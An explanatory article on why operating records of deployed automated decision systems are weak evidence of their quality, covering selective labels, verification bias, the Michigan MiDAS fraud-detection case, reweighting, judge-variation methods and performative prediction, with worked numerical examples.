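# Endogenous evidence in the evaluation of deployed automated decision systems

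## What makes evidence about a deployed system endogenous

Evidence about an automated decision system is endogenous when the content of that evidence depends on what the system did or on the conditions of its use. The word comes from economics, where the value of an endogenous variable arises inside the process under study. The problem comes up whenever an organisation uses software on real cases and must later decide from the results whether to keep it, restrict it or expand its role.

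Suppose a benefits office buys screening software that reads incoming claims and recommends closing those that seem to have no basis. For a year, a caseworker confirms each recommendation before the claim closes. The managers then count 1,000 closures, none recorded as a mistake. Complaints are few, and the caseworkers say they like the software. The vendor now proposes letting the software close such claims without review. The managers' figures are accurate and nobody has hidden anything, but the figures include a wrongly rejected claimant only if she appealed or the caseworker caught the mistake and wrote it down. The managers do not know how often either happens.

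The software here is an *automated decision system*, which means it makes decisions about cases or recommends them to staff. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes such systems in bail hearings, sepsis alarms, school dropout warnings and services for job-seekers, and includes both simple regressions on a few numbers and large language models. A system's *authority* is the set of decisions it may make or influence, and how far it may do so without human review. The vendor is asking for wider authority for the same software. The managers have the *operating record*: the outcomes, incidents, complaints, overrides (cases where staff changed or rejected the output) and staff opinions that accumulate while the system is in use.

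*Independent evidence* is evidence whose collection and content the evaluated system did not influence. If the office drew 200 closed claims at random and gave them to a caseworker who had never seen the recommendations, her verdicts would be almost independent. They would not be fully independent, because a claimant who gave up early after a discouraging letter leaves less information in the file.

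Removing a system's influence on the evidence removes one source of error, but the evidence can still be wrong for other reasons. *Golem.AI* (Blunt 2025) borrows the experimenter's regress from Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch, in which scientists know that a new instrument works because it gives the right result, and know that the result is right because the instrument works. Similarly, an office that scores its software by how often it agrees with past caseworkers assumes that those caseworkers were right. Blunt thinks that hiring and sentencing have no objective standard that could break the circle. Entitlement to a benefit is probably an easier case, because evaluators can check a claim against rules.

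### The loop

The authority an office gives the software determines how it is used. When the office lets the software recommend closures subject to confirmation, it also decides which claims the software handles, whether a person reviews them, how long that person has, and what the claimant is told. These conditions shape the record, because a caseworker with twenty minutes per file will find mistakes that one with two minutes will miss. Managers then use the record to decide again how much authority to give the software. If they grant the vendor's request, caseworkers no longer confirm closures, which removes one of the two ways a mistake can reach the record. The record may then show fewer mistakes in the second year than in the first, even though the software is the same and the office wrongly refuses more people.

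*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a similar feedback loop in machine learning, in which predictions influence the environment, the environment generates new data, and developers retrain the model on that data. In the benefits office, managers receive the data and update the system's permissions rather than the model.

Software that only makes predictions can still influence the evidence about its own performance. Liu and colleagues argue that a predictor in use is a policy intervention, whatever its designers intended. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) similarly treats deploying a predictive model as a causal intervention on the population it predicts. Liu and colleagues distinguish between the risk score, the decision staff make after seeing it, and the outcome for the person. A score that predicts perfectly changes nothing if staff ignore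 it, and in one large pilot that randomised caseworkers' access to a tool for choosing job-seekers' programmes, the caseworkers largely did ignore it. A weak score might still improve outcomes by making decisions more consistent or prompting closer oversight. Good outcomes on the record therefore reflect the combined effect of software, staff and rules. To credit the software, an evaluator needs to know what the office would have done without it, which is usually to follow some manual scheme of rules and priority categories. Liu and colleagues call this comparison the "bureaucratic counterfactual", a term they take from Johnson and Zhang.

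In June 2011 a Kentucky law, House Bill 463, required judges to give more active weight to a pretrial risk score. It asked them to release defendants with low and moderate scores without financial bail unless they justified doing otherwise. Albright's 2019 study of court records, as Liu and colleagues summarise it, found that judges became more lenient overall, and that among defendants with low or moderate scores, white defendants gained more of that leniency than Black defendants. Liu and colleagues warn that before-and-after studies like this rely on strong assumptions, because other reforms often take effect at the same time. Still, the law fairly clearly affected the evidence available for judging the score, because missed court dates and new arrests come from people whom judges released, and judges released a different set of people once the law gave the score more weight.

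A system's influence enters the record by four routes:

- Outcomes go missing, since the office never learns whether a claim it closed would have held up (statisticians speak of selective labels).
- Outcomes change: a claimant who hears that her claim looks weak may stop sending documents, and the thin file then seems to bear the software out.
- Errors go unrecorded, because the person does not appeal, or because a caseworker puts the case right without logging it and so masks the software's own error rate.
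- The system influences its judges, because the caseworkers whose opinion the managers want have spent a year reading its recommendation before they read the file.

### What a clean record is worth

A record is evidence that a system is good only to the extent that the record would have been different if the system were bad. The *likelihood ratio* measures this by dividing the probability of the record if the system is good by its probability if the system is bad. If the ratio is 1, the record does not help distinguish a good system from a bad one.

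For a record with no errors on it the calculation is short. Let p be the share of cases the system gets wrong, and let v, the *visible fraction*, be the share of its errors that end up in the operating record. A single case adds an error to the record only if the system gets it wrong and the error surfaces, which has probability v × p. The case therefore leaves the record clean with probability 1 − v × p. For n independent cases these probabilities multiply, and the likelihood ratio is

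`((1 − v × p_good) / (1 − v × p_bad))^n`

Suppose a good system wrongly closes 0.1% of claims and a bad one 1%, and the office has recorded no errors in its 1,000 closures. The last column below shows how confident a manager should be that the system is good if she initially thought good and bad equally likely. All figures are illustrative.

| Visible fraction v | Chance of a clean record, good system | Chance of a clean record, bad system | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the system is good |
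|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.004% | about 8,500 to 1 | 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 37% | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 90% | 1.09 to 1 | 52% |

If every error is visible, a clean year nearly settles whether the system is good. If only one error in a hundred is visible, a bad system would still produce a clean year nine times out of ten, so the manager learns little from it. When error rates are small, the likelihood ratio is close to e raised to the power n × v × (p_bad − p_good), so a tenfold drop in visibility can be offset by a tenfold increase in volume. A thousand closures at v = 0.1 carry about as much information as a hundred that somebody checked properly. To reach 8,500 to 1 again, the office would need some 10,000 clean closures at v = 0.1, or 100,000 at v = 0.01.

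A recorded error differs from silence as evidence. Its probability is v × p_good under one hypothesis and v × p_bad under the other, so v cancels in the likelihood ratio. Provided the record contains no false alarms, each recorded error therefore counts ten to one against the system, however little the office sees. Low visibility weakens only the evidence from silence. If the year had brought one recorded error instead of none, the evidence would still favour the good system by about 840 to 1 at v = 1, but at v = 0.1 it would favour the bad system by about 4 to 1.

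The type of error also matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) compares analyses that separate types of failure with analyses that combine them. An assessor who combines them can conclude that a modest period of failure-free operation after a failure restores confidence. Recovery can be far harder if the analysis allows for several types, and in one comparison no finite amount of failure-free operation restores 95% confidence after a single failure. The analyses are deliberately conservative, so this result is closer to a worst case than to a forecast. Even so, a complaints log that records only a monthly total would not contain enough detail to analyse failures by type.

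The formula makes two assumptions that will often be false in real offices. One is that v is the same for good and bad systems. A bad system might make errors mainly in the cases of people who rarely appeal. If v were 0.5 for the good system and 0.05 for the bad one, both would have errors recorded at the same rate, 0.05% of cases, and the ratio would be exactly 1 after any number of clean closures. If v were even lower for the bad system, a clean record would be slight evidence against the software.

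The other assumption is that cases are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop it for software in nuclear plants and autonomous vehicles. They find that in some scenarios operation without failure gives less confidence than operation with some failures, and that an assessor who starts with too little confidence will eventually lose more of it as favourable results accumulate. A possible explanation is that a thousand near-identical claims amount to something like one test, and a long run without failures may suggest that the claims were near-identical.

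The manager's conclusion also depends on her starting odds. The table set them at even, and when the ratio is weak, they largely determine her conclusion. Winkler, Smith and Fryback show in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that starting points meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting advice when the record contains no events. They add that figures chosen for caution may backfire when someone uses them in a later decision. They recommend that the analyst use all available information to set the starting odds.

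In practice, managers are not given a value for v. The formula is still useful because it shows them that an office that cannot estimate v even roughly does not know how strong the evidence from its clean year is.

### Noise, changing cases and false reports

Three more familiar troubles can look like endogeneity, and the remedies for them do not cure it.

Sampling noise is the best understood. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends a rule that the statistician Hanley published in 1983, which says that if none of n patients shows an event, one can be 95% confident that its chance is at most 3/n. For 1,000 closures with no recorded errors, the rule bounds the rate of *recorded* errors at 0.3%. To bound the rate of all errors, the office has to divide by v, the probability that an error is recorded. This gives 3% at v = 0.1 and 30% at v = 0.01, so neither case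 rules out a system with a 1% error rate. Another year of closures without a recorded error would lower 3/n but would not change v.

A change in the case population is harder to separate from the system's own effects. In a recession the office receives claims from people who never claimed before, and the software's accuracy may shift even though the software did not cause the change. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists this sort of drift beside changes in which users alter their behaviour in response to the system's outputs. Only the second kind is endogenous, because it would not have happened with the system switched off. The recession would have happened anyway, but claimants would not have learned which phrases get a form past the screen. The two kinds can look the same on a monitoring chart, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats the influence of predictions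 on the world as a distribution shift that deployment brings about. The routine response to drift is to retrain on recent data, but if the system caused the drift, those data carry its influence into the next version.

The benefits office does not deliberately misreport anything, and an auditor who checked every entry against the files would pass it. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, use self-driving cars to make the general point that accurate records can still be poor evidence. Companies testing in California have had to report their mileage and their disengagements. Each company chooses its own vehicles, routes and testing strategy, so its disengagement rate reflects those choices as well as the quality of its software. The state's motor vehicle department does not offer the reports as a comparison between companies, and a newspaper ranking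 based on them could be worthless even if every number in them were true.

Lin and colleagues make an argument and report no new measurements. Some of the problems they raise, such as crash counts reported without mileage, would be misleading even if the system influenced nothing. Their concern overlaps with endogeneity in what they call capture, which covers which events get logged, who defines them, and what happens to the missing ones.

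### Evidence that still counts, and its other names

An operating record is still useful. A ratio of 2.5 to 1 provides some evidence, though it is weak, and a recorded error keeps its full weight. Lin and colleagues say that logs and incident reports remain valuable for detecting and fixing failures.

The distortion can also make a good system look bad. An office that reviews every closure by the software but hardly any by its own staff will record more errors by the software, even if the staff make more. If managers route the hardest claims to the software, its error rate will look high compared with that of caseworkers who handle the easy ones.

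Researchers have described parts of the problem under several names. The best known is *performative prediction*, which *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced for predictions that influence the outcome they aim to predict. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that one can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, however the predictions affect the data, but that the predictions that achieve this are often undesirable. This weakens the case for extending a system's authority because it has been accurate in use.

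R. S. Kim coined the closest term for this subject, *post-deployment criterion endogeneity*, in *Mental AI* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Kim considers software that infers something about a person's mind and then acts on the inference. Suppose the software infers that a user is anxious, frames her ambiguous experiences as anxiety, and keeps asking about them in those terms. Some weeks later, she also describes herself as anxious. The software may have been right from the start, made her anxious, or taught her to describe herself that way. The criterion (the later measurement used as the standard of accuracy) is by then partly an effect of what the software did, and her agreement alone is not enough to determine which of these happened.

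Acting on a prediction can also make a correct prediction look wrong. In *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?*, an essay for Springer Nature Communities, Kim imagines a system that correctly predicts a person's social withdrawal and prevents it. An ordinary accuracy check would count that prediction as a failure, but it would give a good score to a system that predicted withdrawal and then nudged the person into it.

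Kim applies the term only to inferences about mental life, because a self-report of anxiety is partly an interpretation, so a system can change what the measure means. Loan repayment and body temperature keep their meaning even when the system changes their values, and most of what a benefits office records is like loan repayment. Endogenous evidence is a broader category that also includes records whose standard is sound but whose entries are missing.

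Economists have a related worry about experiments. *The Paradox of Policy-Relevant RCTs and Natural Experiments* (Chemla and Hennessy, 2016) uses the term *ex post policy endogeneity* for cases where a government can change policy in response to a trial. Even with random assignment, the responses that researchers measure then depend partly on what the government wants and on what people believed beforehand. In the benefits office, caseworkers who know that the year's figures will determine whether they go on reviewing closures have a reason to log every mistake they find, or to log none if they would be glad to stop.

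## Outcomes that are recorded only for some decisions

Courts and lenders have the same problem as the benefits office, which never learns whether the claims it closed would have held up. A court can't observe whether a defendant it detained would have appeared for trial, and a lender can't observe whether an applicant it rejected would have defaulted. This problem is called *selective labels*, a term from a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. In machine learning, a "label" is the true outcome of a case.

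Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, set the problem out formally. Each case has features X that appear in the data, features U that the decision-maker saw but the data lack, a true outcome Y, and a decision D. If D = 1 (release the defendant, grant the loan), Y enters the record. If D = 0, the entry stays blank. An evaluator wants to know how often the software's predictions are wrong over all cases, and that rate has two parts:

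`P(wrong) = P(wrong | D = 1) × P(D = 1) + P(wrong | D = 0) × P(D = 0)`

The record contains everything needed to calculate the overall error rate except the error rate where D = 0, the cases with no recorded outcome. Suppose a bank approves 70% of applicants and the software's predictions are wrong for 5% of the approved applicants. The software's overall error rate could then be anywhere from 3.5% to 33.5%. Another million applications would not narrow this range, because the outcomes for rejected applicants would still be missing.

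D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem as a graduate student consulting for a microlender that wanted to know whether machine learning could improve on its loan officers. When an officer had made a loan that the software would have refused, the company could check who was right, because the borrower had either repaid or defaulted. When an officer had refused a loan that the software would have made, there was no repayment record to check. D'Amour adds that the visible mistakes mostly cost the lender money, while the invisible ones harm the applicant. Once software makes the decisions, a bank could therefore improve its recorded default rate by refusing more people, and its repayment data would not show how many of them would have repaid.

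### Checking only what the system flags

A refused loan has no repayment history. Somebody could still investigate a claim that software passes as honest, but few offices assign an investigator to a claim that nothing has marked as suspicious. *Verification bias* is the error that arises when a system's output affects how often the true status of different cases is checked. Medical researchers know it well, since doctors mostly order a biopsy after a worrying test result.

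A hypothetical fraud screen processes 10,000 claims and flags 1,000. The office investigates every flagged claim and a random sample of 90 of the others.

| | Claims | Investigated | Found fraudulent | Estimated fraudulent in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 600 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 90 | 9 | 900 |

An analyst who uses only the investigated claims sees 609 frauds, of which the screen caught 600, or 98.5%. But the 90 checked claims stand for 9,000. One in ten of them was fraudulent, which suggests about 900 frauds among the unflagged claims, so the screen caught 600 out of 1,500, or 40%. This scaling-up is the correction that Begg and Greenes proposed for diagnostic tests. If F and U are the numbers of flagged and unflagged claims, and f and u are the fraud rates that investigators found in each group, then

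`share of fraud caught = (F × f) / (F × f + U × u)`

The naive figures overstate how much fraud the screen catches and understate how often it leaves honest claimants alone. Among investigated claims, it left alone only 81 of the 481 honest ones (17%), but scaled up to all claims, it left alone 8,100 of 8,500 (95%). *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a medical example in which a scan seems to detect 91% of disease and clear 58% of healthy patients, but the corrected figures are 57% and 91%. In the fraud example, 60% of the claims the screen flagged were fraudulent, and this hit rate needs no correction because the office investigated all of them. An office that reports only the hit rate gives no information about the fraud the screen missed.

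The 40% is itself imprecise. Each of the nine frauds in the small sample represents a hundred claims, and the sampling error on nine out of 90 leaves a range of roughly 27% to 55% for the share caught. The estimate is even less reliable when missed cases are rare. If only 1% of unflagged claims were fraudulent, a random check of 90 would find none about 40% of the time, and the corrected share caught would then be 100%. Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in published work. A 2004 study of a test for cervical cancer reported a corrected detection rate of 100%, with no missed cases among the women whom doctors had examined further. One missed case would have lowered that rate to 70%. In their simulations of a screening programme with 5,000 participants, of whom 10% had the definitive test, the corrected estimates were right on average but varied about as much as those from a fully checked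 study of 100 people. The corrected estimate was much more stable in a heart-scan study with 32 missed cases, so precision depends more on the number of missed cases found than on the size of the study.

The correction also assumes that only the flag influenced which claims were checked. If caseworkers had picked the 90 claims because something looked odd, the 10% fraud rate would probably be too high for the other unflagged claims. Choosing claims at random rules this out, and a later section covers programmes of random checks. Cronin and Vickers mention an extension for cases where other recorded facts influenced the choice, but caseworkers seldom record their hunches. Without any assumption about the other 8,910 unflagged claims, anywhere from none to all of them could be fraudulent, so the share of fraud caught could be between 6% and 98.5%.

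A related error arises when everyone is checked, but by different methods. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that checking positive results against a better reference test than negative ones makes the test under evaluation look better on both counts. The office would make this mistake if it sent investigators to flagged claimants and only looked quickly at the files of the rest.

Researchers have often missed verification bias in their own studies. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 diagnostic studies from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which had unrecognised verification bias, and another review that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major journals. These reviews are old, and practice in medicine may have improved since, but benefits offices have had less reason to learn about the bias.

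### MiDAS and incorporation bias

The invented office investigated its flagged claims properly, but some evaluations use the system's own output as part of the standard for judging it. This causes *incorporation bias*, and Michigan's unemployment-fraud software is an extreme example.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how it worked in its *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with the benefits that claimants received. If an employer gave only a quarterly total, the software spread the wages evenly over the 13 weeks, so a person who worked in January and claimed in March appeared to have earned wages while on benefits. MiDAS flagged the overlap and sent the claimant a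 questionnaire, sometimes to an address that earlier letters had been returned from, or as a notice in an online account the claimant no longer had reason to open. A claimant who did not answer within 10 or 14 days received a finding of intentional fraud by default. A claimant who ticked "I needed the money" as the reason for believing she was entitled to benefits received the same finding, even if she had denied giving false information. Fraud in Michigan law requires intent, but according to the court, MiDAS had no programming to determine it.

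The agency therefore issued a determination when a person it suspected of fraud didn't reply, and it counted determinations as fraud found. The same rule would raise the invented screen's recorded hit rate. Suppose that half of the 400 honest people it flagged never saw the letter. The office would then record 800 frauds out of 1,000 flags, and the hit rate would rise from 60% to 80%. If nobody received the letter, the hit rate would be 100%.

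While MiDAS ran, its results looked excellent. Charette reports in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that the number of people suspected of fraud rose to five times the old system's average, that fraud findings and fines increased the agency's funds from around $3 million to more than $69 million in little more than a year, and that the agency proclaimed the project a huge success. Established cases grew less than suspected ones. *Inside Michigan's faulty unemployment system that hit thousands with fraud* reports that the agency established nearly 27,000 fraud cases in 2014, roughly double the 2012 figure, with about $57 million in penalties. None of these figures would have been lower if the accusations had been false, at least until claimants began to win appeals.

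The agency turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after a group of claimants had sued. A first, partial review looked at some of the 53,633 cases that the system had flagged and found it wrong 93% of the time, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. The full results came out the next year in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Reviewers went through 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed:

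| How the agency first resolved the case | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer program, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The reversals total about 44,000, or 70%. In January 2024 a state court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of the accused (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

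These figures need some care, partly because the agency reviewed its own decisions. It says that in most of the reversed cases people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat, so MiDAS detected overpayments better than fraud. The gap between 85% and 44% is also weak evidence that investigators made the process more accurate, because the cases that reached them may already have been different, and the court notes that staff could decide cases by following the same decision trees as the software. The extent of the automation is also in dispute. The agency once estimated that only about 14.8% of its determinations potentially came from "auto-adjudication", but in its 2017 count it attributed 64% of the reviewed cases to a computer program. The court remarks that the parties used the term inconsistently.

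The evidence that a claimant's failure to respond did not prove fraud is much stronger. In the review that followed the claimants' lawsuit, examiners overturned every fraud finding that rested on a failure to respond. But they reviewed only people whom MiDAS had accused, so they did not measure how much fraud it had missed.

### Reweighting, and what staff saw but did not write down

When some outcomes are missing, the usual statistical remedy is to weight the cases with recorded outcomes so that they also represent the cases without them. If a bank approves one in four applicants of a certain kind, each approved applicant of that kind counts four times. The weight is 1 divided by the probability of approval given the recorded facts about the applicant. The Begg-Greenes correction follows the same principle, with the flag as the only recorded fact.

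Reweighting requires two assumptions. The first is that the recorded facts explain the selection, so that among applicants with identical records, those the bank approved are no safer than those it refused. The second, called overlap or positivity, is that every kind of case sometimes receives the decision that allows its outcome to be recorded.

An invented example shows what happens when the first assumption fails. Two hundred people apply for a loan with identical forms. A loan officer meets each of them and forms an impression but does not write it down.

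| Impression | Applicants | Approved | Defaults among the approved | Defaults if all had received loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | 100 | 90 | 9 | 10 |
| Shaky | 100 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 14 | 60 |

The analyst sees 200 identical forms, 100 approvals and 14 defaults. Half of the applicants got loans, so each approved applicant receives a weight of 2, and the estimated default rate is 28 out of 200, or 14%. The true rate is 30%. If the officer had recorded her impressions, the analyst could have given each of the nine solid defaulters a weight of 1.11 and each of the five shaky ones a weight of 10, which gives the correct total of 60 out of 200. Without the impressions, every approved applicant gets the same weight, and no weights based on the forms can separate the two groups. If the bank then used software that read only the forms and approved everybody, its losses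 would be about twice what the analyst predicted.

Computer scientists had proposed methods for data in which outcomes are recorded only for some decisions. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) observes that these methods assume past decisions depended only on recorded facts. This is a serious limitation, because an officer meets applicants precisely because she may notice something that is not on the form.

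The second assumption can fail even without hidden information. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, give the example of New Hampshire, where a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If judges detain all such defendants, no reweighting of the released defendants can represent them. They argue that this is normal under selective labels, because outcomes never appear for the cases that people find easiest to refuse.

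When software decides alone, all its inputs are on file, so no unrecorded factor affects which cases it selects. But if it applies a fixed threshold, no case below the threshold has a recorded outcome. The office can then reweight the recorded outcomes to represent all cases only if it makes some exceptions to the threshold.

### Learning from decision-makers who differ

One judge might release a defendant whom another would detain. If a court assigns cases at random, each judge receives a similar mix of defendants, even in features that the court does not record. The more lenient judge's record then includes outcomes for some defendants whom the stricter judge would have detained.

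Say that two judges each receive 1,000 cases at random. The lenient one releases 900 defendants, of whom 90 fail to appear. The strict one releases 700, of whom 56 fail to appear. (These figures are invented too.)

Lakkaraju and colleagues used such differences in a method called *contraction*. The evaluator starts with the 900 defendants the lenient judge released and uses the software's scores to remove the 200 riskiest, leaving 700, as many as the strict judge released. If 35 of those 700 failed to appear, compared with 56 of the strict judge's, the software did better at the same release rate. The evaluator never has to guess an outcome. But the 100 defendants the lenient judge detained stay detained throughout, so the test measures how the software performs when a lenient judge screens defendants first. If the software alone would have released some of those 100, contraction cannot show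 whether they would have appeared. It also cannot test the software at any release rate above 90%.

Chen and colleagues call contraction a heuristic and replace it with the economists' method of *instrumental variables*, in which an outside source of variation (here, the lottery that assigns the judge) does the work of an experiment. The method requires that the judges really differ in leniency, that the assignment has nothing to do with unrecorded features of the case, and that the judge affects the record only through the decision. For two judges, the estimated share of all defendants who would fail to appear if released is

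`(90 − 56) / (900 − 700) = 17%`

This ratio describes the extra 200 people whom the lenient judge released, provided that she also released everyone the strict judge would have. To apply it to all defendants, the evaluator must assume that these borderline cases are typical. More exactly, the effect of the judge's leniency on a defendant's release must be uncorrelated with the defendant's risk, given the recorded facts. Chen and colleagues consider this assumption too strong and derive bounds for use when it fails. It seems unlikely to hold in a court, where judges mostly agree about the safest and the most dangerous defendants and differ about those in between.

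An evaluator can compare the two judges' errors without knowing either judge's total. A judge errs by releasing people who then fail to appear and by detaining people who would have appeared. The number of needless detentions is unknown, but it equals the number of defendants who would have appeared if released minus the number who were released and did appear. Random assignment makes the first of those numbers the same for both judges, so it cancels when the evaluator subtracts one judge's errors from the other's. Per 1,000 cases, the lenient judge has 34 more failures to appear and 166 fewer needless detentions (810 of her released defendants appeared, against 644 of the strict judge's), so she makes 132 fewer errors. This comparison counts the two kinds of error equally. If a missed court date is five times as bad as a needless detention, the strict judge comes out slightly ahead.

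*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) proves this result in general and applies it to a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge there saw a pretrial risk score and release recommendation in a randomly chosen subset of bail hearings. The trial compared the judge's decisions about whether to require cash bail when the recommendation was shown and when it was not. Some defendants pay cash bail and go free, so real bail data are messier than the textbook case. The judge agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but made no fewer errors. The data were interim and came from one county. The method also assumes that defendants did not know whether the judge had the score, since a defendant who learned that he had a bad score might behave differently.

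The trial did not test the software deciding alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only place bounds on its performance. The uncertain cases are those in which the judge required cash bail and the software would have released the defendant. They made up 9.4% of hearings without the recommendation. In each case, either the software or the judge was wrong, but not both. By a formula that D'Amour derives, the hearings without the recommendation would therefore, on their own, leave the difference in error rates uncertain by about 19 percentage points. Using both halves of the trial narrows this range. Even so, the software alone did significantly worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, mainly because it would have required cash bail from too many people who would have stayed out of trouble. This difference was detectable because the software was harsher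 than the judge, and most of their disagreements concerned defendants whom the judge had released.

Chen and colleagues report that earlier studies using contraction found that algorithms can outperform some judges at reducing reoffending. These findings do not contradict the Dane County result, because the algorithms and the measures differed. Contraction compares failures at a fixed release rate, while Ben-Michael and colleagues also count needless bail as an error.

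All of these methods rely on disagreement between decision-makers, which automation tends to remove. If the benefits office uses the same software and threshold in every branch, there is no lenient branch whose outcomes could show what happens to the claims that other branches close.

### Treating expert agreement as the answer

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using cases on which the experts agree. Their method trains a model to predict the human decision. If the model gives a case less than a 5% chance of receiving the decision that would reveal its outcome, the method treats the experts' judgement as the outcome. It then reweights the remaining cases.

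They tried this on data from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The data covered 47,305 children, and the experiments used only the first referral for each child. A model trained only on investigated reports has no examples of reports that every worker would set aside. In the real data, using the workers' judgement to fill in missing outcomes made no difference to measured performance, probably because the workers confidently set aside few reports. In partly simulated data, where they confidently set aside many more, the ordinary model gave poor predictions for those reports and the method corrected them. The standard test on investigated reports did not reveal the problem.

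The method assumes that experts who agree are right. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that agreement might come from shared misconceptions or biases, and that the method does not address unrecorded information in cases where experts differ. A follow-up, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), tested a more developed version in simulations with selective labels. That version did best in every setting except the one that represented its own failure mode. If a system is evaluated against the experts' shared judgement, it is wrong by definition whenever it disagrees with them, so an evaluator could never discover that it had found honest claimants whom every caseworker turned away.

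### Bounds and the recent results

An evaluator who accepts none of these assumptions can still report bounds. In the loan example, 14 of the 100 approved applicants defaulted and the outcomes for the 100 refused applicants are unknown, so the default rate for all 200 lies between 7% and 57%. Mild assumptions narrow the range. If the refused applicants would have defaulted at least as often as the approved ones and at most four times as often, the range is 14% to 35%, which includes the true rate of 30%. If the evaluator had instead assumed "at most twice as often", the range would have been 14% to 21%, which excludes the true rate. Bounds have an advantage over reweighting because the assumption is explicit, so a loan officer can dispute it.

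A wide range may be enough for a decision. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask whether an organisation could replace its current algorithm with one that is more accurate for each of two groups of people and no less fair. A similar question arises in US employment law, where a selection procedure that puts one group at a disadvantage may be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer as well. Liu, Molinari and Velez make no assumptions about how past decisions determined which outcomes are visible. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong classifications and fairness by how similar the two groups' decision rates are. An evaluator can calculate this fairness measure without any outcomes.

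With these measures, they give a test of whether any pattern of missing outcomes could make the current algorithm one of the best available. If none could, they construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. This alternative has to gain more on the cases with recorded outcomes than it could possibly lose on the rest. An organisation would then have grounds to replace its algorithm without knowing how accurate either one is.

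The paper also covers the easier situation, in which recorded facts explain the selection and every kind of case sometimes has a visible outcome. Reweighting then gives exact estimates, with confidence sets and a formal test for a less discriminatory alternative. Like all reweighting, this fails if the selection also depends on something unrecorded, such as the loan officer's impressions. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its software and empirical applications are still in development, so nobody yet knows how often real data will be informative enough for the assumption-free test to reject an algorithm.

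## Outcomes that the system's own output changes

Unlike a lender that refuses a loan, a hospital usually learns what happened in each case. But staff may have acted on the software's prediction and so changed the outcome that the hospital later uses to check that prediction. This is called *performativity*. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) write `p*(x, ŷ)` for the chance of an outcome for a person with characteristics x who receives prediction ŷ. The outcome is performative if this chance changes with ŷ while x stays the same. For example, a lender that charges a borrower more because it predicts default may make default more likely.

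In a hypothetical hospital, a model scores 2,000 patients for the risk of a dangerous complication. It flags 1,000 of them with a risk of 40% and gives the other 1,000 a risk of 10%. Both figures are exactly right for patients who receive only ordinary ward care. The outcomes recorded later depend on how staff respond to the flag.

| Staff response to the flag | Complications among the flagged | Complications among the rest | AUC | Effect on patients |
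|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary care only | 400 | 100 | 0.70 | None |
| An effective extra treatment | 200 | 100 | 0.60 | 200 fewer complications |
| Withdrawal of care as futile | 600 | 100 | 0.77 | 200 more complications |

The AUC (area under the curve) measures *discrimination*, a model's ability to tell patients who had the complication from those who did not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient from the first group had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient from the second, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The model scores lowest on this measure where it helped and highest where it did harm. A prediction is called self-defeating if it prevents the outcome it predicts and self-fulfilling if it brings that outcome about.

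An evaluator has to keep three questions apart:

- Was the prediction right about what would have happened if nobody had acted on it?
- Did the action help?
- Do the predictions match the outcomes on file?

The operating record directly shows only whether predictions matched outcomes. If a model predicts a 40% risk of complications for flagged patients and 20% of them have complications after treatment, the result is equally consistent with a correct prediction and a treatment that halved the risk, or with a true risk of 20% and a treatment that had no effect.

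### Models that seem to decay because they work

Hospitals expect a predictive model to lose accuracy as patients and practices change, and many monitor for it. In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) point out that using a model should itself change behaviour, and therefore the outcomes in later data. They argue that the better the model and the treatment work, the faster the model will appear to degrade, and that refitting it to recent data may not be the best response.

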